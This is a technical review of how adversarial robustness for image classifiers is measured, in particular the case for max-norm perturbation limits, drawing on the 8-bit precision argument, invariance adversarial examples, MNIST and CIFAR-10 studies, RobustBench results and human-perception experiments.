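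The third premise, which the paper leaves implicit, is the reason to use the max norm. Limiting the change in each coordinate separately is the same as limiting the largest change, however many coordinates change. An l2 limit could guarantee this only by keeping the length of the whole perturbation below the precision of a single coordinate, which would rule out almost all the perturbations that the precision argument allows.

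The argument is about how a classifier should treat the data it receives. Whether people would notice the change is a separate matter.

### What 8-bit storage discards

According to Goodfellow and colleagues, 8-bit image files discard all information below 1/255 of the range, which is one grey level. But when an image has already been stored, rounding to the nearest level removes only changes smaller than half a level. If a pixel has a stored value of 100 and an attacker adds 0.4, rounding returns it to 100, but if the attacker adds 0.6, it becomes 101. If the software drops the fraction instead of rounding, a reduction of only 0.1 turns 100 into 99.

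When every value rounds back to the original, the classifier receives the original file and gives the original answer. The first two premises hold in this case, but the conclusion is trivial because an attacker who has to submit a file cannot change anything.

An attacker who changes the scene before the camera records it can alter the file with changes smaller than one level, because light in a scene does not come in whole levels. A point with a brightness of 100.49 is recorded as 100, and brightening it by 0.02 makes the recorded value 101. Suppose a colour photograph has 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values, and the fractions that rounding removes are evenly spread. An attacker who shifts every value in the scene by a tenth of a level will change about 15,000 of the recorded values, each by a whole level in the direction the attacker chose.

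Rounding has turned a small change everywhere into a larger change in some places, but the average recorded change is still a tenth of a level. If a linear classifier has weights of equal size, its score shifts on average by as much as it would without rounding, and the randomness from rounding is less than 1% of that shift. Engineers use the same effect, called dithering, when they add noise before rounding so that averages preserve detail finer than one level. A sum of many readings can therefore reveal differences too small for a single reading to show reliably.

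The panda image is an awkward example of the precision argument because two accounts of it conflict. Goodfellow and colleagues equate its ε of 0.007 with one grey level, a change that ordinary rounding would not remove, but Goodfellow later said the 8-bit image stayed the same. For ordinary rounding to remove a change of 0.007, one level would have to be more than 0.014, and the range from black to white more than 3.57 units on GoogLeNet's input scale. Neither account gives that range. If the later account is right, the panda fits the argument well, because the network reacted to fractions of a level that the original file could not have contained.

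But attacks do not need such fractions. Carlini and Wagner made Inception v3 misclassify images by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel. Flipping that bit raises an even level by one and lowers an odd level by one, so the attacker can choose whether to change a value but not in which direction. The altered image survives 8-bit storage, so the first premise does not apply to it. Calling a one-level change meaningless therefore requires another reason, such as that the random noise in a photograph is larger.

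### Changes smaller than the noise

Nobody can recover a change that storage discards, but a change smaller than the noise is still in the data, so the third premise fails for it.

Suppose a camera adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of σ to every value, and an attacker may also have added a perturbation η that moves every value by ε. An ideal observer, one that makes the best possible use of the data, knows the original image and η and has to decide whether the attacker added it. The observer does the following:

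1. Subtract the original image, which leaves the noise and possibly η.
2. Multiply each remaining value by the matching entry of η and add up the products.
3. Compare the total with a threshold.

Without η, the total averages zero. With η, it averages $\lVert \eta \rVert_2^2$. Its standard deviation is $\sigma \lVert \eta \rVert_2$ in both cases, so the gap between the averages, measured in standard deviations, is

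$$d = \frac{\lVert \eta \rVert_2}{\sigma} = \frac{\varepsilon\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

The table shows how $d$ grows when each change is a tenth of the noise. It assumes the attacker adds η half the time, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Number of values changed | $d$ | How often the observer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 784 (an MNIST digit) | 2.8 | 92% |
| 3,072 (a CIFAR-10 image) | 5.5 | 99.7% |
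| 150,528 (a 224 by 224 colour photograph) | 39 | all but about one time in 10⁸³ |

A single pixel value gives the observer almost no evidence of a perturbation, but all the values in a photograph together leave almost no doubt. Although the observer only detects the perturbation, if η is the typical difference between two classes, detecting it is the same as classifying the image. The earlier example of 784 weak coordinates with a highly predictive sum was such a case.

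The result depends on the noise being independent. Suppose the camera's exposure also varies, brightening or darkening the whole image by a random amount with a standard deviation of σ. If η brightens every value by σ/10, the observer's $d$ is only about 0.1 however many pixels there are, because averaging cannot remove an error that all the pixels share. But an attacker can choose a pattern that brightens half the values and darkens the other half. Exposure does not affect this pattern, so its $d$ is still 39.

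The formula is also a problem for the max norm. Against independent Gaussian noise, the evidence that a perturbation adds depends on its l2 norm. An l2 limit would keep that evidence small, but a max-norm limit would have to shrink as $1/\sqrt{n}$ to do so.

Tanay and Griffin raised a related objection in 2016, when they wrote that choosing the max norm on grounds of digital precision was "reasonable but arbitrary". Changing one pixel in the corner by ε gives the same max norm as changing every pixel by ε, although the second change is larger to a person. It is also much larger to the ideal observer, whose $d$ is 39 for the second change and 0.1 for the first. Tanay and Griffin considered the choice of norm a technical point with little practical importance, except that it determines the direction of an attack.

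Goodfellow and colleagues knew that tiny changes can carry a signal, and they compared the behaviour of a linear model to "accidental steganography". Steganography hides a message inside something that looks ordinary, and one common method writes the message into the lowest-order bits of a picture. Those bits in the photograph in the table can hold 18,816 bytes, or roughly ten pages of text. In their comparison, the model responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even when other signals in the image are much stronger.

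The comparison explains how an attack works, but it also counts against the third premise, since a hidden message is informative even though each altered bit means nothing by itself. Ignoring such a signal is justified only if it is irrelevant to the class, which its small size in each coordinate does not show.

### What "well separated" adds

The fourth premise excludes tasks in which a tiny change can alter the correct class. Suppose the task is to decide whether an image's average brightness is above 0.5, and one image has an average of 0.499. Raising every value by one level brings the average to 0.503, so a classifier that kept its old answer would be wrong.

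A classifier can give one answer throughout each box if inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart in the max norm. Their boxes then never overlap, so no point has to receive two different labels. This condition can hold for any ε and does not depend on sensors or file formats. Once ε is larger than the storage precision, the argument has to rest entirely on this separation between classes.

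The same reasoning supports a ball around each input, instead of a box, if inputs from different classes are always more than a certain l2 distance apart. The choice between the max norm and the l2 norm therefore depends on which separates the classes of a particular dataset better.

### Limits far above the precision of the data

The limits researchers use are much larger than the precision argument can support. The table shows how many 8-bit values an attacker can give one mid-grey coordinate under several limits, for pixels on the 0 to 1 scale.

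| ε | Size in grey levels | Possible stored values |
|---|---|---|
| below 0.5/255 | less than 0.5 | 1 |
| 1/255 | 1 | 3 |
| 8/255 | 8 | 17 |
| 0.25 | about 64 | 127 |

For a CIFAR-10 image with no values near black or white, a limit of 8/255 on the change in each coordinate allows 17 to the power of 3,072 image files, a number with 3,780 digits. If the limit is below half a pixel level (0.5/255), the only file allowed is the original.

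Goodfellow and colleagues gave a separate defence of their ε of 0.25 on MNIST. Although the digits contain some grey, each pixel roughly records whether there is ink. A classifier should therefore be able to handle changes within a range 0.5 wide. They add that people read the altered images without difficulty.

This is the precision argument on a much coarser scale. If blank paper is 0 and ink is 1, the attacker can raise a blank pixel to 0.25 at most and lower an inked one to 0.75 at most. Rounding every pixel to the nearer of 0 and 1 therefore restores all the blank and fully inked pixels. It doesn't restore the grey pixels, most of which are along the edges of strokes. The attacker can raise one of these from 0.4 to 0.65, for example, so that it rounds to ink instead of blank.

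In the original argument, "precision" was a property of the equipment that anyone could look up, but in the defence of 0.25 it means the smallest difference that matters for reading a digit, which is a claim about the task. When Goodfellow and colleagues explain why weight decay needs a smaller coefficient than adversarial training, they refer to the ε "associated with the precision of our features" and then give results for an ε of 0.25, although MNIST files store pixel values in steps about 64 times smaller.

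Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) noticed the same gap. In *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, they summarize how different papers choose a limit, and they list Goodfellow and colleagues' limit as the precision of the image in theory and something larger in practice.

The ink defence does not work for photographs, because their values are not bunched at two extremes. Rounding can undo changes of up to 8 levels only if the permitted shades are at least 17 levels apart, which leaves 16 shades from black to white. Even then, it would not undo an attack on a photograph, because the original values lie anywhere between those shades. If the values are evenly spread, a shift of 8 levels moves 47% of them to the next shade, changing each of those by 17 levels. As with the camera, rounding concentrates the change in fewer values without reducing its average size. The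 common limit of 8/255 therefore needs a different justification.

### The comparison with Euclidean distance

In a 2016 lecture, Goodfellow gave a second argument for preferring the max norm to the l2 norm, which measures ordinary straight-line distance. One slide shows three changes to images, each with an l2 norm of 3.96. The first changes the true class, the second is random noise that leaves the class unchanged, and the third turns the image into "rubbish" that belongs to none of the classes. An l2 limit that permits the harmless noise therefore also permits the change of class.

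According to the slide, 3.96 is actually small: "We typically use 7!" This figure matches the usual MNIST setting of 0.25 per pixel, because changing all 784 pixels by 0.25 gives an l2 norm of 0.25 × √784, or 7. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Security and Privacy* (Goodfellow, 2017) includes the same slide.

These lengths are dangerous under an l2 limit because an attacker can concentrate the change in a few pixels. Switching $k$ pixels from blank to full ink has an l2 norm of $\sqrt{k}$, so a limit of 3.96 lets the attacker switch about 16 pixels, and a limit of 7 allows 49. That is enough to add or erase a stroke. Noise that moves every pixel by 0.141 also has an l2 norm of 3.96, but its max norm is 0.141, compared with 1 for the redrawn stroke. A max-norm limit of 0.141 therefore allows the noise but rules out the stroke.

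The 2016 slides list *Adversarial Perturbations of Deep Neural Networks*, by David Warde-Farley and Goodfellow, among their sources. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) sets out the reasoning that leads from such comparisons to the max norm. In his account, researchers want to know how a classifier performs on inputs that are not in any dataset, but asking people to label every altered image is slow and expensive. They therefore copy the original image's label to everything near it, and need a definition of "near" that keeps the copied labels correct.

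The 2014 paper had already described adversarial training as using a "heuristic labeler" that copies labels from nearby points. In the 2018 version, the limit on the change exists mainly to allow this copying. The precision argument required ε to be small enough for the change to be meaningless, but for copying labels, ε should be as large as possible without changing the class, so that the test covers more of the input space. Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that perturbations are meant to be too small to see, and would prefer to test on every possible input if they could all be labeled.

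To compare the norms, Goodfellow looked for the closest pairs of MNIST images with different labels, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. The last row of the table is a 4 with uniform random noise added.

| Pair of images | l0 | l1 | l2 | Max norm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| closest by l0 (3 and 7) | 63 | 35.0 | 4.86 | 1.0 |
| closest by l1 (7 and 9) | 91 | 19.9 | 3.21 | 0.996 |
| closest by l2 (4 and 9) | 110 | 21.7 | 2.83 | 1.0 |
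| closest by max norm (4 and 9) | 121 | 34.0 | 3.82 | 0.76 |
| a 4 and the same 4 with noise | 784 | 116.0 | 4.8 | 0.3 |

By the l2 norm, the noisy 4 is farther from the original 4 than some 4s are from a 9. The l0 and l1 norms have the same problem. Only the max norm puts the noisy 4 closer to the original than every image of a different digit is.

Uniform noise favours the max norm because it changes every pixel by a small amount. A single faulty pixel that switches from blank to full ink would favour the l2 norm instead. The digit would be just as readable, but the change has a max norm of 1, which is larger than the smallest max-norm distance between different digits, 0.76. Its l2 norm is also 1, far below the smallest l2 distance of 2.83. Goodfellow concedes that the noise example makes the other norms look bad and that l0 and l1 can do better in other cases. His advice is mainly against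 l2 and applies mainly to recognising objects in images.

### Boxes and balls of equal volume

Fawzi and colleagues objected to an early version of this comparison, from a talk Goodfellow gave at a 2015 summer school in Montreal. The talk compared an l2 ball of radius 3.96, which contained both a natural 3 and a natural 7, to a max-norm box with an ε of 3.96/28, or 0.141. The box blocked the class changes that had succeeded in the ball.

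The result was almost guaranteed. The box's corners, its farthest points, are exactly 3.96 from the centre, so the ball contains the whole box. In 784 dimensions, the ball's volume is more than 10²⁴⁵ times that of the box. A region that much larger will contain more troublesome images, whatever its shape. Fawzi and colleagues point out that choosing a ball small enough to fit inside the box would bias the comparison the other way.

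They propose comparing regions of equal volume instead. When the number of coordinates is large, a box with limit ε has the same volume as a ball with radius

$$r = \varepsilon\sqrt{n}\,\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi e}} \approx 0.48\,\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$$

The ball of radius 3.96 then corresponds to a box with an ε of about 0.3, roughly twice the limit in the talk. Fawzi and colleagues thought the max norm was probably still the better choice for digits, because MNIST images are close to black and white.

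Goodfellow's distances from 2018 support that guess. The regions around two images stay apart if each extends less than half the distance between them. For the digits in the table, this allows a box with an ε of just under 0.38 or a ball with a radius of just under 1.42. That ball has the same volume as a box with an ε of about 0.10. The max norm therefore lets researchers copy an image's label across a far larger region before the regions for different digits overlap. This compares only digits in the dataset. Someone could still draw a different digit inside the box, so researchers have also tested the labels with people.

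For other images, the l2 norm can do better. Fawzi and colleagues constructed a task of telling a drawing of a basketball from one of a football, where the distinguishing features are pale grey (about 0.9) on white. No pixel differs by more than 0.11 between any two of the drawings. A box with an ε of 0.11 around the basketball therefore contains the football, and even an umbrella that belongs to neither class. The l2 ball of equal volume contains neither the football nor the umbrella.

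A max-norm limit blocks the large changes to a limited number of pixels that distinguish MNIST digits, but it allows all of the faint changes to many pixels that distinguish the drawings in this example. Fawzi and colleagues conclude that no norm is right for every application.

The argument for the max norm is weaker for photographs at the usual limits than for digits. An l2 limit of $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, just large enough to reach a corner of the max-norm box, would also let an attacker change a fraction ε² of the coordinates across their full range. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this is one pixel in 16, or 49 of 784. On a 224 by 224 colour photograph, with ε = 8/255, it is about one value in 1,000, equivalent to 49 whole pixels out of 50,176. Redrawing 49 pixels can turn one digit into another, but in a photograph it would usually leave only a few specks.

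The attacker could also spread the budget over 1% of the photograph and change each value there by about 0.31. This could matter if the class depends on a small detail, such as a marking that distinguishes two species of bird. But the budget is too small to repaint a large object at full contrast, as an attacker can with a digit.

*Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard, ANN-based brain models* (2025) used both kinds of limit on images of this size. It matched a max-norm limit of 3/255 with an l2 limit of about 5, roughly the length of a perturbation that changes every coordinate by the full 3/255, and reports that the two were approximately equal in practice. At such small limits, the comparison with Euclidean distance gives little reason to prefer either norm.

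## Whether every input inside the bound keeps its label

Copying an image's label to every input in the box that the limit ε sets around it is safe only if all those inputs have the same true label as the image. This condition can fail even when the boxes around different MNIST digits don't overlap, because a box may still contain an image that people would read as another digit.

### Inputs that change class while the answer stays the same

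Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, describe two opposite errors a classifier can make inside the box. They assume an oracle, $O$, which gives each input its true label or rejects it as belonging to no class. In their experiments, a group of people acts as the oracle. Let $x$ be an original input that the classifier $f$ labels correctly, and $x'$ an input within ε of it:

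- $x'$ is a sensitivity adversarial example if $f(x') \neq f(x)$. This is the usual kind.
- $x'$ is an invariance adversarial example if $f(x') = f(x)$ but $O(x')$ is a different class from $O(x)$.

The second definition needs the limit on distance as much as the first does. Without the limit, an attacker starting from a picture of an 8 could submit any ordinary 3 that the classifier already mistakes for an 8.

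An ordinary robustness test counts an invariance adversarial example as a success for the classifier. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same answer for every input. No perturbation can change its output, so it has no sensitivity adversarial examples. Its poor accuracy on unaltered images would reveal the problem, but a classifier can be accurate on those images and still ignore changes that alter the correct label.

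### The trade-off between the two errors

Suppose a faint change with a max norm of 0.4 turns an image of a 4 into a 9, while random noise with a max norm of 0.5 leaves it a readable 4. A classifier that is robust up to ε = 0.3 may still misread the noisy 4, and one that is robust up to ε = 0.5 has to call the redrawn image a 4, although it is now a 9. No value of ε requires the right answer on both images.

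Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with the oracle if, for every input, all inputs of the same class are closer to it than any input of another class. The usual norms are not aligned. In one of their examples, replacing the goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple changes the image by 19 in l2 norm, and random noise of the same norm leaves the goldfinch plainly visible.

They also prove that constructing an aligned distance is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. Someone with an aligned distance can store one example of each class and give any new input the label of the nearest stored example. That example always comes from the input's own class, so the label is always right. Conversely, someone with a perfect classifier can define an aligned distance by setting the distance between two inputs to 0 if they have the same label and 1 otherwise.

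Tramèr and colleagues conclude that robustness within a norm limit may never amount to robustness against adversarial examples in general. Their result still allows a small, safe limit, because alignment is a much stronger condition than label preservation. Alignment requires every 3 to be closer to every other 3 than to any 8, whereas a label-preserving limit only has to be smaller than the smallest change that moves the original into another class. If the limit is too large, a classifier that passes the test must be wrong on some inputs inside the box, whereas if it is too small, the classifier may or may not fail on harmless changes outside it.

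The smallest perturbation that changes an image's class also varies between images. A 1 needs only a short extra stroke to become a 7. Jacobsen and colleagues found that some pairs of digits are easier to convert than others, so a single ε for the whole dataset can be too large for some images and needlessly small for others.

### Redrawing digits inside the box

To find out how often labels change in practice, Tramèr and colleagues built an attack on MNIST that does not use a classifier:

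1. Take training images of other digits and make copies that are slightly rotated, shifted, sheared or resized.
2. Choose the copy closest to the original image, considering only target digits that tend to give convincing results, such as a 7 or a 4 for an original 1.
3. Move each pixel of the original towards that copy, by at most ε.

The researchers applied the attack to 100 test images. One researcher also altered 50 images by hand in an image editor that enforced the bound. Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the people who saw the image agreed on a label other than the original.

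| Altered images | Label changed at ε = 0.3 | Label changed at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| automated | 21% | 37% |
| handmade | 26% | 88% |

The unaltered digits caused almost no disagreement, as all the evaluators gave the same label to 98 out of 100.

The 21% probably reflects a looser standard than the 70% threshold, and seems to count every image for which a new label received the most votes. Jacobsen and colleagues, reporting an earlier version of the study, give the same overall rate but say that people reached 70% agreement on a new label for only 14 of the 100 images and on the original label for 74. Even if the rate is 14%, an ε of 0.3 does not preserve every label, although it is less than half the distance between the closest images of different digits.

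The researchers then tested a network that Huan Zhang and colleagues had published in 2019. For 87% of test images, a proof guaranteed that the network gives the correct label everywhere in a box with an ε of 0.4. On the automated examples at that limit, the network returned the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people on only 63%. On the handmade examples, it agreed with people on 12%.

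A network that never changed its answer would get exactly these two scores, because people kept the original label on 63% of the automated examples and 12% of the handmade ones. The proof is valid and the network behaves as the proof guarantees, but it is a mistake to treat the original label as correct throughout the box.

Tramèr and colleagues also compared several networks on the examples that had changed people's labels. The table gives the share of these examples to which each network gave the new label.

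| Network | Examples at ε = 0.3 | Examples at ε = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| undefended ResNet-18 | 33% | 51% |
| Binary-ABS, a defence that reported 60% robust accuracy at 0.4 | 0% | 8% |
| trained with PGD at 0.3 | 0% | 16% |

Every network did at least as well at 0.4 as at 0.3, because a larger change is more likely to alter a network's answer.

The comparison at 0.3 involves few images. If 21 attacks succeeded, the undefended network's 33% is seven of them, and the undefended baseline scored 0% in the earlier version of the study. Tramèr and colleagues provide better evidence that robust training makes this error more common. They trained a series of networks with PGD at limits from 0 to 0.4, and the networks trained at larger limits agreed with people less often. A network trained at 0.2 did worse than an undefended one even on examples at 0.3 and above, where its training had not required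 it to keep its answer.

A network can learn to ignore such changes because MNIST contains no examples on which doing so would cause errors. Its digits are centred, upright and nearly black and white, so a simple property can predict the label without defining the digit. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of the number of pixels brighter than one half, which is a fairly good sign of an 8 in MNIST and is robust to perturbations of 0.4.

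They show with a made-up task how a test can favour such a property. Each input has one feature that is 0.5 or −0.5 and defines the class, and another that is 1 or −1 and matches the class 99% of the time. An attacker may change each feature by up to 0.99. A classifier that uses the first feature fails every time, since the attacker can reverse its sign. A classifier that uses the second never changes its answer, so its measured robust accuracy is 99%. But when the attacker changes the true class by reversing the sign of the first feature, this classifier still gives its original answer.

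One partial remedy was to rotate and shift the training digits before perturbing them, which makes accidental regularities less reliable. Networks trained this way agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation limits still did worse than an undefended network.

### What the true label of a black-and-white digit is

If every pixel of a digit is exactly 0 for blank paper or 1 for ink, thresholding at 0.5 undoes any perturbation with an ε below 0.5. The altered image therefore keeps all the information about the original digit, yet people can read it as another digit. Jacobsen and colleagues show pairs of images, such as a 1 and a 4, that look quite different but become identical after thresholding.

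People respond to contrast between neighbouring areas. With an ε of 0.4, an attacker can draw a new stroke by raising blank pixels from 0 to 0.4, which gives it a contrast of 0.4 with the background. The attacker can also hide an old stroke by lowering it from 1 to 0.6 and raising the background around it to 0.4, which leaves a contrast of only 0.2. The new stroke is then easier to see than the old one. With an ε of 0.3, the new stroke has a contrast of 0.3 and the old one still has 0.4. The two contrasts are equal when ε is one third, which may partly explain why the success rate of handmade examples rose so sharply between 0.3 and 0.4.

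Whether the label has changed depends on whether it describes the digit someone originally wrote or the digit the image now shows. A bank that scans cheques wants to know what the customer wrote. If it knows that its faulty scanner shifts each pixel by less than 0.5, it should threshold the scan to recover the original digit, whatever the scan looks like. But if someone sketches a digit in shades of grey, there is no earlier black-and-white version to recover, and the right label is the digit a reader sees.

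The evaluators in the study answered the second question, whether people can still read the digit. They weren't told that the pixels had started as black or white, or how far they might have moved. With that information and a suitable tool, they could have restored the originals too. The argument that an ε of 0.25 is acceptable because it preserves whether each pixel had ink relies on the first meaning, that the original can be recovered. Goodfellow and colleagues also said that people could read their altered digits, which satisfies the second. FGSM follows the network's gradient and does not try to draw a new digit, so its images can be readable even when others inside the same bound are misleading.

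The upper limit on ε depends on what "label" means. If the label is the digit someone wrote, the test is fair as long as a classifier could still recover the original image's class, which for purely black-and-white digits means any ε below 0.5. If the label is the digit people see, ε has to stay below the size at which someone can change the image enough that people see a different digit. On MNIST, that size is below 0.3 for some images.

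### Distances between classes in real datasets

Thresholding cannot restore an original photograph, but researchers can check whether boxes around images of different classes overlap. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) measured the max-norm distance from each training image to the nearest training image of another class. The table gives the smallest such distance in each dataset, with pixels on the 0 to 1 scale. If ε is less than half that distance, boxes around training images of different classes do not overlap.

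| Dataset | ε that Yang and colleagues treat as typical | Smallest distance between classes | Half that distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 0.369 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 0.106 |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.094 | 0.047 |
| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of ImageNet classes) | 0.005 | 0.180 | 0.090 |

The SVHN figure leaves out three of 73,257 images because one picture was duplicated with conflicting labels and another was very noisy. Restricted ImageNet also had a few duplicates and noisy images. Distances from test images to training images of other classes were slightly larger in all four datasets.

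When the boxes do not overlap, a classifier can label every input in them correctly by giving it the class of the nearest possible image. Yang and colleagues infer that accuracy and robustness need not conflict on these datasets, and that current networks fall short because of how people train them.

The measurements support small values of ε, such as 8/255 on CIFAR-10, which is less than a third of the 0.106 at which boxes could begin to overlap. They are evidence against an ε of 0.4 on MNIST, where the boxes around at least two training digits of different classes overlap, so no classifier can label every input in both boxes correctly.

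But these distances are only between images in the datasets, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other images of different classes could be closer together. Building their classifier would also require every possible image of each class, so knowing that it exists doesn't show how to train it. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) adds that classes can be well separated even when an image is closer to an image from another class than to other images from its own. A classifier that copies the label of the nearest training image would then make mistakes on ordinary inputs.

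### When people misread altered photographs

Even when the boxes are separate, people may not see the same object throughout each one. Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018), in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, tested this on 100 CIFAR-10 images with an ε of 0.1, just below the 0.106 in the table. They divided 99 participants into three groups, and each participant labeled 25 images, choosing one of the ten classes for each.

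Sharif and colleagues showed images to three groups of people. The first group saw unaltered images and labeled them correctly 91% of the time. The second saw images from a PGD attack that was modified to keep each image structurally similar to the original, and was right 79% of the time. The third saw images from a version that reduced this similarity as much as it could within the same limit, and was right 36% of the time.

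The third group was also less confident, averaging 3.04 out of 5 compared with 4.45 for unaltered images. Participants had to choose a class even if they saw no clear object, and the attack aimed to make the images dissimilar without targeting a particular new class. Many of the errors may therefore come from images that had become unreadable, which are not invariance adversarial examples. Whether an image became unreadable or came to show a different class, its original label no longer describes what people see.

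Sharif and colleagues used an ε of 0.1, more than three times the usual 8/255. They took the value from the 2014 paper on FGSM, which applied it to preprocessed data, where it may have been only about 13 grey levels. On their 0 to 1 scale, it is 25.5 grey levels. They note that a lower limit might make it impossible to fool people.

There is less evidence for limits between 8/255 and 0.1. Tramèr and colleagues cite a 2018 paper by Co and colleagues, in which a perturbation of 16/255 makes a photograph of a cat look like a print on a shower curtain. Both "cat" and "shower curtain" are valid ImageNet labels, and random noise of the same size has no such effect. This is a single image, with no count of how many people would relabel it, and a cat printed on a curtain is arguably still a picture of a cat. Tramèr and colleagues also cite perturbations of 32/255 by Tsipras and colleagues that can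 gradually turn one CIFAR-10 class into another. Some defences still aim for robustness at 32/255, which Tramèr and colleagues think may be too much.

### Network and human accuracy at 8/255

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, ranks networks by the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced within a fixed limit. In April 2026, its best result on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was 73.71%, for a network that classifies 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. An ordinarily trained network scored 0%, and the network that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD in 2017 scored 44.04%. A method called MeanSparse reached 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack adapted to it lowered this to 73.10%.

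Work from 2026 has not beaten the record. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (Huang, Chen and Lin, 2026) reached 72.03% under AutoAttack, with a higher accuracy of 95.13% on unaltered images. In June, *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still listed the record-holding network first.

That network comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024). AutoAttack fooled it on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the team and GPT-4 then labelled the altered versions of those images. The three people were right on about 64% of them on average, 25% lower than on the unaltered versions. If people labelled all the remaining images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

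Bartoldson and colleagues counted an altered image as valid if at least two of the four labellers gave the original label, or if one did so with high confidence. By this standard, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most labellers made the same mistake as the network, such as seeing another animal in an image labelled "horse". The others showed no clear object.

These images lower the CIFAR-10 network's score, because it is marked wrong when it changes its answer to the one people give. To score 100%, a network would have to answer differently from people on every image of this kind. The redrawn digits instead raised the certified MNIST network's score, because it was marked right for keeping a label that people no longer gave.

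| Images counted | Best network | Estimated human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| all 10,000 | 73.71% | 90.46% |
| without the 727 invalid images | 79.49% | 96.46% |

Removing the invalid images raises the scores of both networks and people, but people still score about 17 percentage points higher. Changed labels therefore prevent a perfect score, but they do not explain why networks do worse than people.

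The human figures are rough. Only three people took part, all from the research team, and the assumption that they would make no mistakes on the other 7,371 images favours them. The attack also favours them because it was designed to fool the network, not people. For the same reason, the 727 invalid images are not a full count of the boxes in which a label can change, and an attack designed to mislead people might find more.

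Bartoldson and colleagues reached a similar ceiling with a different method. They trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of synthetic data and extrapolated the trend, which levelled off at about 90% even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Matching their estimate of human accuracy would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the specialised processors available in 2024. The agreement between the two ceilings is suggestive, but the extrapolation goes far beyond any network they trained.

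Greater robustness at 8/255 seems to make networks classify images more as people do. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) started from random noise and adjusted it until a network assigned it to a chosen class with more than 90% confidence. For an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, the resulting images varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with about 10 for natural images of one class. The network was therefore confident about a very wide range of images in which people would see nothing.

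Across 18 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to accept images from fewer dimensions, although even the most robust were far from the number for natural images. The digit networks of Tramèr and colleagues showed the opposite trend, agreeing less with people as their training limit grew. The two studies measure agreement with people differently, but the trade-off would explain the contrast if 8/255 is too small to change most labels in CIFAR-10, while limits of 0.3 and 0.4 are large enough to change many in MNIST.

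## Whether the bound matches what people notice and what attackers do

Papers often justify a max-norm limit by saying that people cannot see changes within it, so an attacker who stays within it will escape notice. This combines a claim about vision, that changes within the limit are invisible, with a claim about security, that attackers need invisible changes. Either could be true without the other. A change of 8/255 will still fool a system that nobody is watching, even if people can see it, and an attacker may have easier methods than making invisible changes.

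### When a change becomes noticeable

Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether any norm predicts when people notice a change. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 measured attacks with a norm on the pixels. About a fifth of those assumed without evidence that the norm matched human perception, half used it because earlier papers had, and the rest gave no reason.

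If a norm matched perception, each image would have a threshold norm at which changes became noticeable, so all just-noticeable changes to that image would have the same norm. To test this, Sen and colleagues asked people to start with a photograph and press a key to strengthen a change step by step until they could just see it. Participants could return to the original at any time.

The photographs, each 299 by 299 pixels, showed a panda, a macaw and a cat, and each was changed in ten ways. Eight of these changes moved a chosen set of colour values towards mid-grey, all by the same number of levels. The other two followed the perturbations from FGSM and PGD. The results cover only the 42 of 68 participants who passed an attention check in which heavy noise suddenly appeared.

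| Photograph | Change | Values changed | Median size when noticed, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | central patch of 8 by 12 pixels | 288 | 35 |
| cat | central patch of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 12 |
| cat | scattered red values | 288 | 62 |
| cat | red values around the eyes | 288 | 37 |
| panda | central patch of 101 by 101 pixels | 30,603 | 6 |
| panda | whole image | 268,203 | 9.5 |

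The max norm of each change is its size in levels, so no single max-norm threshold fits both patches on the cat. A threshold in another norm could fit both. If $s$ values all change by $a$ levels, the p-norm is $a\,s^{1/p}$, which is the same for the two patches when $p$ is about 4.4.

No p-norm can explain why people noticed one change to the cat's red values, the one around the eyes, much sooner than the other. Both changes alter 288 values, so they have the same p-norm whenever they have the same size in levels. People also noticed the change to a patch of the panda image sooner than the change to the whole image. No p-norm can explain this either, because changing more values by the same amount never lowers a p-norm. Sen and colleagues suggest that the edge of the patch stood out against the panda's black and white fur.

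The results for FGSM are just as hard to reconcile with a norm. When participants first noticed FGSM noise on the panda, its median l1 norm was 1,068,581 levels, or about 4 levels for each colour value, which is half the common limit of 8. They did not notice a shift of the whole image towards mid-grey until it reached 9.5 levels. Both changes move nearly every value by the same amount, so at the same number of levels they have almost the same p-norm, whatever the value of p. The shift mainly lowers the contrast, whereas FGSM can brighten one pixel and darken its neighbour, which adds grain.

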